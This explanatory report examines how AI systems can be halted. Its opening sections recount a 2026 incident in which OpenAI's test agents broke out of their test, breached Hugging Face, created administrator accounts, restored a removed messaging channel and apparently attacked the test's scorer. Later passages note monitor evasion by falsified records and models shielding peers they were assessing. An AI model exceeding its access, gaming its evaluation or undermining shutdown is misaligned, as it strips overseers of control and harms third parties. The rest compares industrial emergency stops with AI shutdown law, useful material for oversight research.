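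OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This improves detection, but a person had already received a relevant alert on 27 June, two weeks before the breach, and staff did not stop the test. The company's 30-minute rule addresses that failure more directly, because it makes a pause the default unless responders identify a false alarm. The June alert was not false, so staff would have had to stop the test if the alert had been severe enough for the rule to apply.

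The halt of 5 July failed in a different way. It stopped the agents, removed the known faults and, as a side effect, erased the agents' messages. But OpenAI restarted the test on 7 July, before the people in charge understood that the agents had been working together. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again and set up a new way to exchange messages.

Hugging Face did better with less information. Its security team, helped by its own AI agents, detected the intrusion and expelled the intruders. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company could tell that an autonomous system was responsible but not which model powered it. It could act without finding the source because it needed nobody's permission to block access to its own systems. The attack involved tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, and the company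 later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

That defence did not stop the agents. From 13 to 19 July they returned to OpenAI's own networks and eventually gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the intrusion until 20 July, three days after it had approached Hugging Face as a possible victim.

Reaching every copy took even longer. The last one that OpenAI reports finding was shut down ten days after the alert of 19 July, although every copy was on the company's own infrastructure. Responders also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. Stopping the test alone could not ensure that the agents stayed out, because a restarted system might have used any of these accounts to get back in.

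The agents do not seem to have been trying to avoid shutdown. Perez quotes an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, which found that the attack was mainly a way to work out how the test's automated scorer operated. Some of the agents' actions still had the effects of resistance. They restored a channel that the operator had removed, and they gained enough control over OpenAI's systems that a halt could have become harder to enforce. A system that disregards limits while pursuing its task can weaken an off-switch even if it has no goal involving the switch.

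Most of this history rests on OpenAI's own account, though outside security advisers checked its key findings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision of 27 June and the slow shutdown at the end of July. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Its plans include better tools for halting tests and clearer rules about who decides to pause or end them.

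### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

Before the intrusion, OpenAI had committed in its published safety policy to "halt further development" of a model whose risk reaches the level it calls critical, until it has specified adequate safeguards (Fortune, 2026). Safety experts argued that the July incident might already have met this condition. The policy is voluntary, and OpenAI itself judges when a model has reached the critical level.

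OpenAI then paused part of its training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that the company had suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned run on hold. It did so because of the July incident and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the critical level in cybersecurity. Smaller training runs and tests continued. Whether this fulfilled the promise depends on how much evidence is needed to say that a model has reached a level, which the promise left to OpenAI to decide.

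TechSpot notes that OpenAI never said when the slowdown began, and raises the question of how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders influenced the decision. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lieu, reports that OpenAI had halted some internal activities with a new model by 10 August, while members of Congress were pressing for an AI Kill Switch bill. OpenAI faced a recent failure, a new risk assessment and political pressure at the same time, so outsiders cannot tell which was decisive.

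OpenAI wrote that pausing was very expensive and delayed its research. It estimated that the new monitoring alone would add about 20 per cent to the computing used by the monitored models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, saw no need to pause.

The September pause had a clearer trigger. On 20 September an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring detected the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and the job stopped after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added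 two independent barriers.

The September stop was much faster than the 22 days in the summer, but it may still have missed the company's own 30-minute limit, which applies to alerts about a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the September alert was of that kind, the stop took about five times as long as the limit allowed.

Some of the pressures on OpenAI that month favoured a pause. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, describes resignations, public warnings from former researchers and chief executive Sam Altman's talk of a joint pause with competitors, who might not agree to one. Demand was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan. Pausing training may free some computing power for customers, so a pause that month could have cost OpenAI less than usual.

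OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was also delaying a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at its tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

All of these decisions by OpenAI delayed future products and left services that customers were already using in place. Anthropic did withdraw a service in use in June, but only under a government order. These few cases from two companies cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that a developer's willingness to pause training is weak evidence that it would voluntarily withdraw a popular model.

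### A halt within 35 seconds

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a new central system of the same name for halting models in its research systems. The system tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training, testing and data processing, and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards the company uses from training to public release.

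The halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so, as 日本時事新聞 explains, it works even if the researcher who wrote a program didn't include a way to stop it. This corrects a weakness that the July response exposed, when staff spent several days finding and closing down different kinds of work.

The 35-second delay occurs because models need permission to produce output, and the infrastructure briefly stores the result of each permission check so that it doesn't have to check again at every step. After someone orders a halt, a model can keep using a stored permission until it expires. The licensed chips that Petrie proposed would work similarly, but their permissions would last for days rather than seconds. OpenAI is working to reduce the delay to zero.

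Control Room also stops model output when Control Room itself fails. An agent that disabled it would therefore halt its own work, and a responder would not need to repair the switch to stop the agent. However, a fault in this central system could interrupt all the research that depends on it. A company can accept such interruptions more easily for experiments than for a product that millions of people use.

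The 35 seconds begin with the decision, so they do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September those steps may have taken up most of the two and a half hours. That extra time matters when agents act quickly. If the 17,000 recorded events at Hugging Face were spread evenly over 48 hours, about three would have occurred in 35 seconds and nearly 900 in two and a half hours. OpenAI has shortened the wait in one situation by automatically stopping a training job when monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, without waiting for a human decision.

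The figure also applies only to research. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use a new model in their daily work, where it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages, its source code and parts of its infrastructure. The company calls this a major change in risk. Once staff or the public are using a model, the company relies more on the model's training, filters and monitoring than on isolation. Stopping a model quickly would be at least as valuable then as in research, but it would interrupt the work of employees or customers.

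Finally, stopping agents at the model does not reverse what they have already done or end what they have started elsewhere. If OpenAI had used Control Room on 19 July, the agents on its research systems would have stopped in about half a minute, but staff would still have had to find and remove the 22 administrator accounts.

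## Emergency stops in other industries: equipment and operators

Refineries, railways and airlines have relied on emergency stops for decades, while OpenAI announced its central halt system only in November 2026. Feldgoise and colleagues begin their explanation of AI kill switches with the shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which are standardised and widely used. Engineers can estimate how often such systems will fail. The evidence on the people who have to decide whether to stop comes from surveys and accident reports, and it is much less encouraging.

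### How a process plant shuts itself down

A refinery or chemical plant normally has two control systems. One keeps temperature, pressure and flow at the values the operators want. The other, the safety instrumented system, consists of sensors, a logic unit and shutdown valves. It takes no action until a measurement crosses a danger threshold, then brings the plant to a safe state in a fixed order. An expert quoted in Operations Engineer's *Safety all the way through* says it acts "only when something else has gone wrong". Perez describes it as one protective layer among several. Operators can respond to alarms before it acts, and relief valves and physical containment limit the damage if it fails.

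The 61508 Association (2015), an industry group named after an international safety standard, gives several reasons for keeping a plant's shutdown system separate from its normal controls. The main one is that a fault in the controls should not also disable the shutdown. If both relied on one pressure sensor and it stuck at a low reading, the controls would let the pressure rise and the shutdown would never start. Separation also lets engineers change the controls without disturbing the shutdown system, and makes the shutdown system easier to validate. The association wrote its guidance for plants that buy products combining the two systems, where separation is easy to lose.

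Engineers can also choose what happens when the equipment fails. A typical shutdown valve needs power to stay open, and a spring closes it if the power is lost, so a blackout or a cut cable shuts down the process. Perez notes that this is the dominant practice in the industry, though the main standard does not require it.

The drawback is an occasional needless shutdown. Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Instrumented Systems Proof Testing* classes the faults that cause these as safe failures, and faults that keep the system from working when it is needed as dangerous failures. A needless shutdown is obvious at once, but a valve that has jammed open may go unnoticed until an emergency. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, therefore wants plants to test their systems at set intervals to reveal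 such faults. It also wants them to control who can access the software.

### The probability of failure on demand

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a shutdown system will not work when a dangerous condition requires it. This probability rises between tests because hidden failures have more time to develop.

Call a complete set of sensor, logic unit and valve a channel. Suppose that a channel develops dangerous hidden failures at a rate of λ = 0.02 a year, and that engineers test it once a year (T = 1) and repair whatever they find. Right after a test, the channel works. After t years the chance that it has failed is about λt, which reaches 2 per cent just before the next test. The average over the year is

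λT/2 = 0.02/2 = 0.01

so a single channel fails on about 1 demand in 100.

A second channel that can shut down the plant by itself helps a great deal if the two fail independently. The chance that both have failed after t years is (λt)², and its average over the year is

(λT)²/3 = 0.0004/3 ≈ 0.00013

or about 1 demand in 7,500. Multiplying 1 in 100 by itself would give 1 in 10,000, which is too optimistic, because both channels are at their least reliable at the same time, just before the annual test.

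In practice some failures have a shared cause. Both valves may come from the same faulty batch, or one technician may miscalibrate both sensors. Let β be the share of failures that disable both channels together. If β is 10 per cent, the average becomes

((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2 ≈ 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

or about 1 demand in 900.

| Arrangement | Fails on about one demand in |
|---|---|
| One channel, yearly test | 100 |
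| Two independent channels, yearly test | 7,500 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared, yearly test | 900 |
| Three channels, 10% of failures shared by all, yearly test | 1,000 |
| Two channels, 10% of failures shared, test every six months | 1,900 |

With two channels, shared failures make up about nine-tenths of the remaining risk, so a third channel adds little protection here, while testing twice as often halves the risk.

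These figures assume that failures are random and unrelated to when emergencies occur. Neither assumption holds if something, such as an intruder, can disable both channels. If there is a 5 per cent chance that it has done so by the time of an emergency, the stop fails at least 1 time in 20, and adding more channels within its reach does not help. It may also cause the emergency itself, so that the stop is needed exactly when the channels are disabled. Regular tests also offer less protection, because an intruder could restore the channels for each test and disable them again afterwards.

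In 2017, Perez relates, investigators at a petrochemical plant, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, found malicious software built to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, its last line of defence. They discovered the software, which they later named Triton, only because it had accidentally put the controllers into their fail-safe state and shut down the plant. The fail-safe design worked because the attackers had made a mistake, and more careful attackers might have left no sign until the plant needed to shut down. A second controller of the same make would not have counted as an independent channel, because anyone able to reprogram one could probably reprogram the other.

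An AI agent with broad access to its operator's systems could be in the same position as these attackers. The operator may count revoking the agent's credentials and switching off its server as two ways to stop it, but if one administrator account controls both, that account is a shared cause of failure. OpenAI's agents gained this kind of access in July 2026. Using a second AI model to watch the first has a similar weakness. Copies of the same model may share blind spots, and the models that Song's team tested often protected the model they were supposed to assess.

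### How often pilots break off a landing

The best statistics on whether people use an available stop come from aviation. In a go-around, the crew breaks off a landing, climbs away and tries again. Airlines require a go-around when an aircraft close to the ground is unstable, for example too fast, sinking too quickly or off its flight path. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017), about 4 per cent of approaches are unstable, and only about 3 per cent of those end in a go-around.

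The foundation, which works on aviation safety, commissioned research on the reasons. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey in which 2,340 pilots described either their last go-around or their last landing from an unstable approach. Pilots who had experienced both within five years were randomly assigned one to describe, so differences between the groups should not simply reflect how cautious or bold the pilots were. The table gives average answers from these pilots.

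| Pilots' answers | Went around | Landed anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (six-point scale) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| We made the right decision (six-point scale) | 5.74 | 3.51 |
| Pressure from peers or the profession to land influenced us (four-point scale) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| Commercial pressure to land influenced us (four-point scale) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Pressure from the company to land influenced us (four-point scale) | 1.27 | 1.25 |

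Before the decision, the groups differed by far the most in how dangerous the situation seemed to them. Pressure from colleagues and schedules played a small part, and direct pressure from the company hardly differed between the groups. Some of the approaches that pilots abandoned were in fact more dangerous, with more frequent wind shear and wet or icy runways. Pilots may also remember an approach as riskier because they abandoned it. The survey is therefore better evidence of what pilots believed about their decisions than of what caused those decisions.

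Most unstable approaches end in an ordinary landing, so the 3 per cent figure is not a measure of recklessness either. But the foundation's analysts estimate that a decision to go around could prevent about half of all aviation accidents. The pilots who landed also leaned, on average, towards agreeing that they should not have decided to land.

### Why operators hesitate

People learn to discount a warning that has often proved unnecessary. A pilot who lands safely from an unstable approach has one more reason to think the rule is too strict. Blajev and Curtis describe non-compliance with it as the accepted norm across the industry.

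Early on 15 November 2014, alarms at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas, indicated high pressure in equipment that contained liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical. Perez quotes the investigators' finding that staff blamed a long-standing problem with condensate, which they believed to be mostly water. Two workers then opened valves to relieve what they took for routine pressure, according to the CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*, from the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. The chemical drained out and its vapour killed both workers, and two colleagues died responding to a distress call. The alarms had worked, but the familiar condensate problem helped to hide the danger, and staff who thought they were dealing with water had no reason to order an emergency shutdown.

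On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital's automated order router malfunctioned when the New York market opened. While processing 212 customer orders, it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC, the US securities regulator, found that an internal system had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error before trading began. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a summary of the case, explains that these emails were not meant as system alerts and that staff did not review them before the opening. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* records that Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

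A second reason to hesitate is that a stop can itself do harm. Crews reported that about one go-around in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. At that rate, if the 388 crews who land from unstable approaches all went around instead, nearly 40 would face such an outcome. Blajev and Curtis therefore do not want more go-arounds regardless of the risk. They propose new criteria, partly because the current ones may call for go-arounds when the risk of landing is very low. Pilots already regard the current criteria as unrealistic, which gives them another reason to ignore the rule.

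Operators of public machines worry about pranks. Perez reports that Washington's transit authority at first avoided drawing attention to the stop buttons on its escalators because someone might press one for fun and make riders fall. It decided to put up prominent signs only after an escalator had strangled a rider. The British train company Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

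People may also be unsure whether the decision is theirs. Pilots who continued an unstable approach were more likely to say that the cockpit's authority structure had inhibited them from calling for a go-around. Among pilots who went around, 56 per cent recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13 per cent of those who landed. US federal law assigns emergency shutdown in chemical plants to qualified operators. Another worker who spots the danger first may only have the right to refuse work that could cause death or serious injury.

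In the escalator accident at Boston's Davis station, any bystander had the authority to stop the escalator. The Nightly's *Escalator accident* reports that anyone may press the red button in an emergency. Yet about a dozen people walked past the trapped man before someone called the emergency number after roughly 18 minutes, according to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026). Indifference doesn't fully explain this, because two passers-by briefly tried to pull the man free. They may not have noticed the button, or may not have known they were allowed to use it. Perez also cites research by Richard Philpot and colleagues, who found that at least one bystander steps in during nine out of ten public conflicts.

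Deference to automation is the cause with the least direct support in these cases. Perez describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's judgement even when it is wrong, and notes that attention fades when a person watches a process that rarely needs intervention. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the policies rely on a check people cannot perform. But people also override machines that are right. In the go-around survey, pilots who landed were not reliably more likely to have been flying on automation when they noticed the instability, so deference probably does not explain much of the 97 per cent. Deference is a more plausible risk for someone who supervises an AI system all day and has no independent view of what it is doing.

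### Remedies and their record

An automatic trip, such as a plant's safety instrumented system, avoids operator hesitation because engineers set the threshold beforehand, but it needs maintenance. Knight's old code had a similar safeguard, a function that stopped the router from sending more orders once the customer's order was filled. Programmers had moved that function and never retested it. In July 2012, a technician failed to copy new code to one of the servers, and that server later ran the old code without a working limit.

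For aircraft, Blajev and Curtis think that automated alerts during approach and landing could be the most effective remedy. An alert leaves the decision to the pilot but makes the problem harder to explain away. The best sign that compliance need not be so low is that a couple of airlines said, off the record, that their crews comply nearly every time. Blajev and Curtis do not explain how these airlines manage it.

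In the nineteenth century, railways took much of the decision to stop away from drivers. If a train stalled, the guard walked back along the line and clipped small explosive charges to the rail, which went off under the wheels of the next train. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, which Perez consulted, a driver who heard one had to stop, and had to treat the absence of any further signal as a sign of danger. Engine drivers, guards and gatekeepers all carried the charges, so the people likely to be near an obstruction could stop a train without asking anybody. As trains got faster, guards eventually had to walk too far for the method to be practical. Crews can now instead clip a wire across the rails, which automatically turns the signals behind them to danger.

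After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California tried to clarify who has the authority to shut down a refinery. Since October 2017, refineries have had to guarantee every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, and the qualified operator in charge of a unit the authority to order one. Limiting who can order a shutdown makes sense where stopping equipment in the wrong sequence can itself release hazardous material, but it also means that an operator can turn down a good recommendation.

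Protecting people from punishment for stopping is probably necessary but clearly not enough. Depending on the group, only 3 to 7 per cent of pilots said their company reprimands crews for going around, while 43 to 50 per cent said it reprimands them for unstable approaches. The incentives mostly favour going around, but crews still rarely do it. Blajev and Curtis also blame managers, who they say have largely ignored the problem. They want airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew.

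Practice can make a stop less dangerous and so easier to order. Go-arounds are officially a normal manoeuvre, but most crews perform them so rarely that their skills suffer. Go-arounds are harder for pilots with little experience on an aircraft type and for crews who receive complicated radio instructions during the climb. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend training for go-arounds that begin at different points in the approach.

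Publicity about the stop buttons may have helped in Boston, where the transit authority ran a campaign after the death at Davis station. When the same escalator trapped another person in July 2026, someone stopped it within about two minutes, according to Perez. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead pressed the button and that the trapped person hurt a hand. This is only one case, and a rider that close may have been more likely to react than a passer-by on the stairs.

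People who call for a stop also need to know that someone has received the call. In 2013 a motor fault filled a London Underground carriage with smoke at Holland Park station, and passengers pulled the alarm. Perez reports that they saw no response and could not open the doors, so about thirteen of them, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found the same kind of failure at Clapham Common station ten years later, when around 100 passengers left a train by themselves. In both cases the alarm worked as designed, but passengers exposed themselves to a new danger because they got no answer.

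### Acting early, and keeping a stopped system safe

The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019 is a rare example of authorities halting a widely used system before they knew what was wrong with it. Two of the aircraft had crashed, one flown by Lion Air and the other by Ethiopian Airlines. Within days of the second crash, China grounded the model on 11 March, the European regulator on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March. The American order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing, because an airliner's safe state is on the ground.

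These regulators acted before investigators had determined the cause, but only after a second crash. The American regulator, which had certified the aircraft, was the last major regulator to ground it. Because several authorities could each ban the aircraft from their own airspace, one regulator's delay could not keep it flying everywhere.

The conditions for returning to service were as important as the order itself. The American regulator lifted the ban in November 2020, after specifying the work each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The fault lay in how an automated flight-control system interacted with a sensor and the pilots, so the remedy included new software and new training. The return depended on evidence that the risk had gone. Perez points out that the order set no date for it and did not require the accident investigation to be complete. OpenAI applied a much weaker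 test in July 2026, when it restarted its agents before understanding what they had been doing.

Shutting down a locomotive contributed to a disaster in the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope about seven miles above the town. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. That night a fire broke out in the locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. The air pressure slowly leaked away and the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town at about 1:15 a.m., and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

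The firefighters had carried out the emergency stop correctly, but they wrongly assumed that a train with its engine off would stay where it was. Unlike a plant's shutdown valve, which becomes safe when it loses power, this train became dangerous. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules about securing parked trains, covering cabs, controls and unattended trains loaded with dangerous goods. An AI system may likewise be maintaining something that would lapse after a shutdown, such as a schedule that nobody else maintains or an automatic safeguard that expires unless the system renews it.

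### What carries over to AI

The engineering principles of separation, failing towards the safe state and regular testing apply to off-switches with little change.

Failure rates for industrial equipment do not carry over to AI systems. Engineers can collect them for valves and sensors that many plants use for years, whereas AI developers change their models and software every few months. An operator could try to estimate the rate from trials. An off-switch that fails 1 time in 100 would still work 300 times in a row about 5 per cent of the time, so ruling out that rate with reasonable confidence takes about 300 trials without a failure. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 900 would take about 2,700. Even then, the trials would measure only accidental failures and would reveal little about a system that complies during trials and resists in an emergency.

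Choosing the threshold is harder too. An engineer can work out the pressure at which a vessel will burst and set the trip well below it. Nobody has a comparable gauge for an agent's misconduct, which may consist of many steps that each look reasonable. Some progress seems possible. Perez cites *SafetyDrift* (2026), in which Dhodapkar and Pishori tested a monitor that detected about 95 per cent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance. But a capable agent, unlike a chemical reaction, might falsify the records that such a monitor relies on.

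Findings about operators from accident investigators and psychologists should carry over better, because people also decide whether to halt AI systems. However, the 3 per cent figure can't be used to predict their behaviour. A pilot shares the danger of a bad landing, while someone running an AI service is usually safe from its harms and may have far more revenue at stake. Commercial pressure, which pilots rated as a minor influence, could therefore affect AI operators much more.

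The consequences of a false stop vary widely among AI systems, so the evidence needed to justify a halt should vary too. Abandoning a landing to go around exposes passengers to some risk, but pausing an internal test, such as the one OpenAI's staff let continue on 27 June 2026, would have delayed some research and endangered nobody. A weak suspicion is enough to justify halting such a test. A system that allocates a region's electricity is closer to the train at Lac-Mégantic, and its operator needs to know what will keep the grid stable before switching the system off.

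## Who has the legal power to order a shutdown

The American aviation regulator could ground the 737 MAX because it already had the legal power. Few AI laws give anyone a comparable power. Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, technical standards and companies' safety policies, and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something. Three of those seven provide a way to stop a system in operation.

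| Instrument | What it can stop |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A high-risk system in operation, or the supply of a general-purpose model |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | A system in operation |
| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | A system in operation |
| Korea's 2026 Framework Act on AI | The provision of a system that breaches its safety duties |
| China's 2023 and 2026 measures (two instruments) | A service or a flow of information |
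| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee's right to use a system |

Some of these have little to do with danger. The Californian Act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer has disabled the system's ability to label its output as AI-generated.

The proportion would be seven in 28 rather than seven in forty if the thirteen state laws on chatbots were counted as one. Perez also leaves out laws on activities that existed before AI, such as driving. Texas, for instance, must suspend, revoke or restrict the authorisation of an automated vehicle that is not safe to operate. The survey therefore shows that few AI laws provide for stopping a system, but a regulator may still be able to halt one under another law.

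### The three laws that reach a running system

Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a safe state. The article does not oblige anyone to use the button, and the Act does not define a safe state. Many general-purpose agents will not count as high-risk.

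Article 26(5) requires a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a high-risk system, to suspend its use of the system if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the provider and the authorities. But the deployer itself decides whether it has such a reason, and its suspension doesn't stop others from using the system.

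Neither article applies yet, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Perez notes that the Act gives no public authority the power to use these operational stops. National authorities can, however, order a company to recall a dangerous system, and the Act's definition of a recall includes disabling the system's use. An authority could achieve much the same result this way, but more slowly, since it may give the company up to 15 working days to comply.

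Article 93(1)(c) is the only binding provision in the survey that applies to general-purpose models themselves. It lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. Because the measure only affects a model's availability on the market, it would not have stopped the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026, which were running inside the company.

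In Korea, the head of a central government agency may request an emergency shutdown to prevent urgent harm to someone's life or body, and the company must comply unless it has a legitimate reason not to. This power would suit a malfunctioning medical robot but fits a cyberattack or financial collapse poorly, because the threat to life may be indirect and the company could cite its doubts about the danger as a legitimate reason to refuse.

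Article 12 of Vietnam's law requires developers and providers to urgently fix, suspend or withdraw a system after a serious incident, and lets the authorities order suspension or withdrawal if necessary. This combination of company duty and state power goes further than the EU Act does for a running system. Its weakness is that the duty begins only when an incident occurs.

Perez finds that none of the forty instruments fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve, or when the system may run again. An authority in Hanoi or Seoul can order a company to halt an agent, but if the agent works through the six sites described earlier, other companies may control most of those sites.

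### What developers have promised

As of October 2026, according to Perez, three developers' frameworks and the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading companies signed in 2024, included promises to delay or withhold the development or deployment of a model. These promises concern models that are not yet in use, so they do not commit a company to shutting down a deployed one. They have no legal force, and each company decides whether the conditions that trigger them have been met.

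A company can also change its promises. Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026) covers a public statement criticising that decision. OpenAI, by contrast, strengthened its safeguards in November. They require a review before a model passes from research to staff use and again before release, and they call for a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the model is safe enough. A review before release may keep a dangerous model off the market, but it does not commit the company to withdraw a model that later proves dangerous.

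In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checks on new capabilities. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Perez points out that the proposal addresses the pace of development but leaves open who may stop a system that is already running.

### The American proposals

California came close to requiring an off-switch in 2024. Senate Bill 1047 would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used an exceptional amount of computing power. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed the ability to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training and every copy of the model under its control. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for ordering one. Operators of large computing clusters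 would have needed a similar ability to cut off their customers.

The bill would not have let any official order a shutdown directly, but the state's attorney general could have asked a court for one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and did not account for where a model was used.

Federal law has no dedicated power of this kind either. Executive Order 14,409, issued in June 2026, does not specify who may order a deployment halted, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Within days, the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models offline. It also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, and OpenAI complied under protest. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's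 conclusion that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal standard for when to use it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most detailed attempt to supply one. Representative Ted Lieu drafted it as an amendment to the Homeland Security Act, and the U.S. House of Representatives recorded its introduction as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

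- It operates an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers that technology to others, for example as an online service.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

If "the technology" in the third condition means a particular model, the bill would not cover any model in the year of its release, because the model would have had no revenue the year before. Claude Fable 5, for example, would have been exempt in June 2026. Reading the term to cover all of a company's large models together avoids this problem. The Secretary of Homeland Security could settle the meaning in the yearly update of definitions that the bill requires.

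Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model's output, cut off all users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps, or another proportionate one, after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The Secretary would act through the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event would qualify, provided they happened outside structured testing:

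1. Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
2. Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
4. The system pursues a goal nobody intended, for example by altering its safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

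The bill would require the Secretary only to consider mandating a graduated response framework. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu went further when announcing the bill, saying it would establish a graduated response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The framework's measures would include slowing a system down, disabling one of its capabilities and moving dependent operations to a backup. They would apply on evidence of a "credible risk", whereas an emergency order could be issued only after an incident has happened.

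A company ordered to act would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users, and confirm that it had complied, and the government would check. The bill therefore settles what to preserve, one of the three matters that Perez finds neglected elsewhere. It does not specify how several companies should coordinate a stop. It also does not specify when the system may run again, because it sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for lifting it.

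The bill allows fines of up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, which is why news reports differ on the amount. Either fine requires notice and a chance to be heard. A company that only just qualified, with $500 million a year from the technology, would earn about $1.4 million a day from it, and the higher fine would be nearly fifteen times that. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company could pay it while continuing to run the system. The Attorney General could also go to court, which may be the more serious threat for the largest companies.

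A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would have 60 days from the order to seek review by the federal appeals court in Washington. The bill provides no compensation to a company that the government halts by mistake.

The bill also leaves out a large class of systems. Rep. Ted Lieu has said that the bill as written would not affect models with published weights, because companies can't fix such models after release, according to an article posted by his office.

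### Where the proposals stand

On 16 September 2026 Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a second federal proposal, the AI Emergency Button Act, by unanimous consent, a procedure that a single objection defeats. The bill would require companies to build an emergency shutdown button for superintelligent models, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, a fellow Republican, objected. He said it would be "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day and wanted hearings with people from the industry first, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026).

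Feldgoise and colleagues also list Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean among the proposals to require kill switches. They note that only some of these proposals would let officials order a company to use its switch. Without that power, a company required to have one could still decline to use it.

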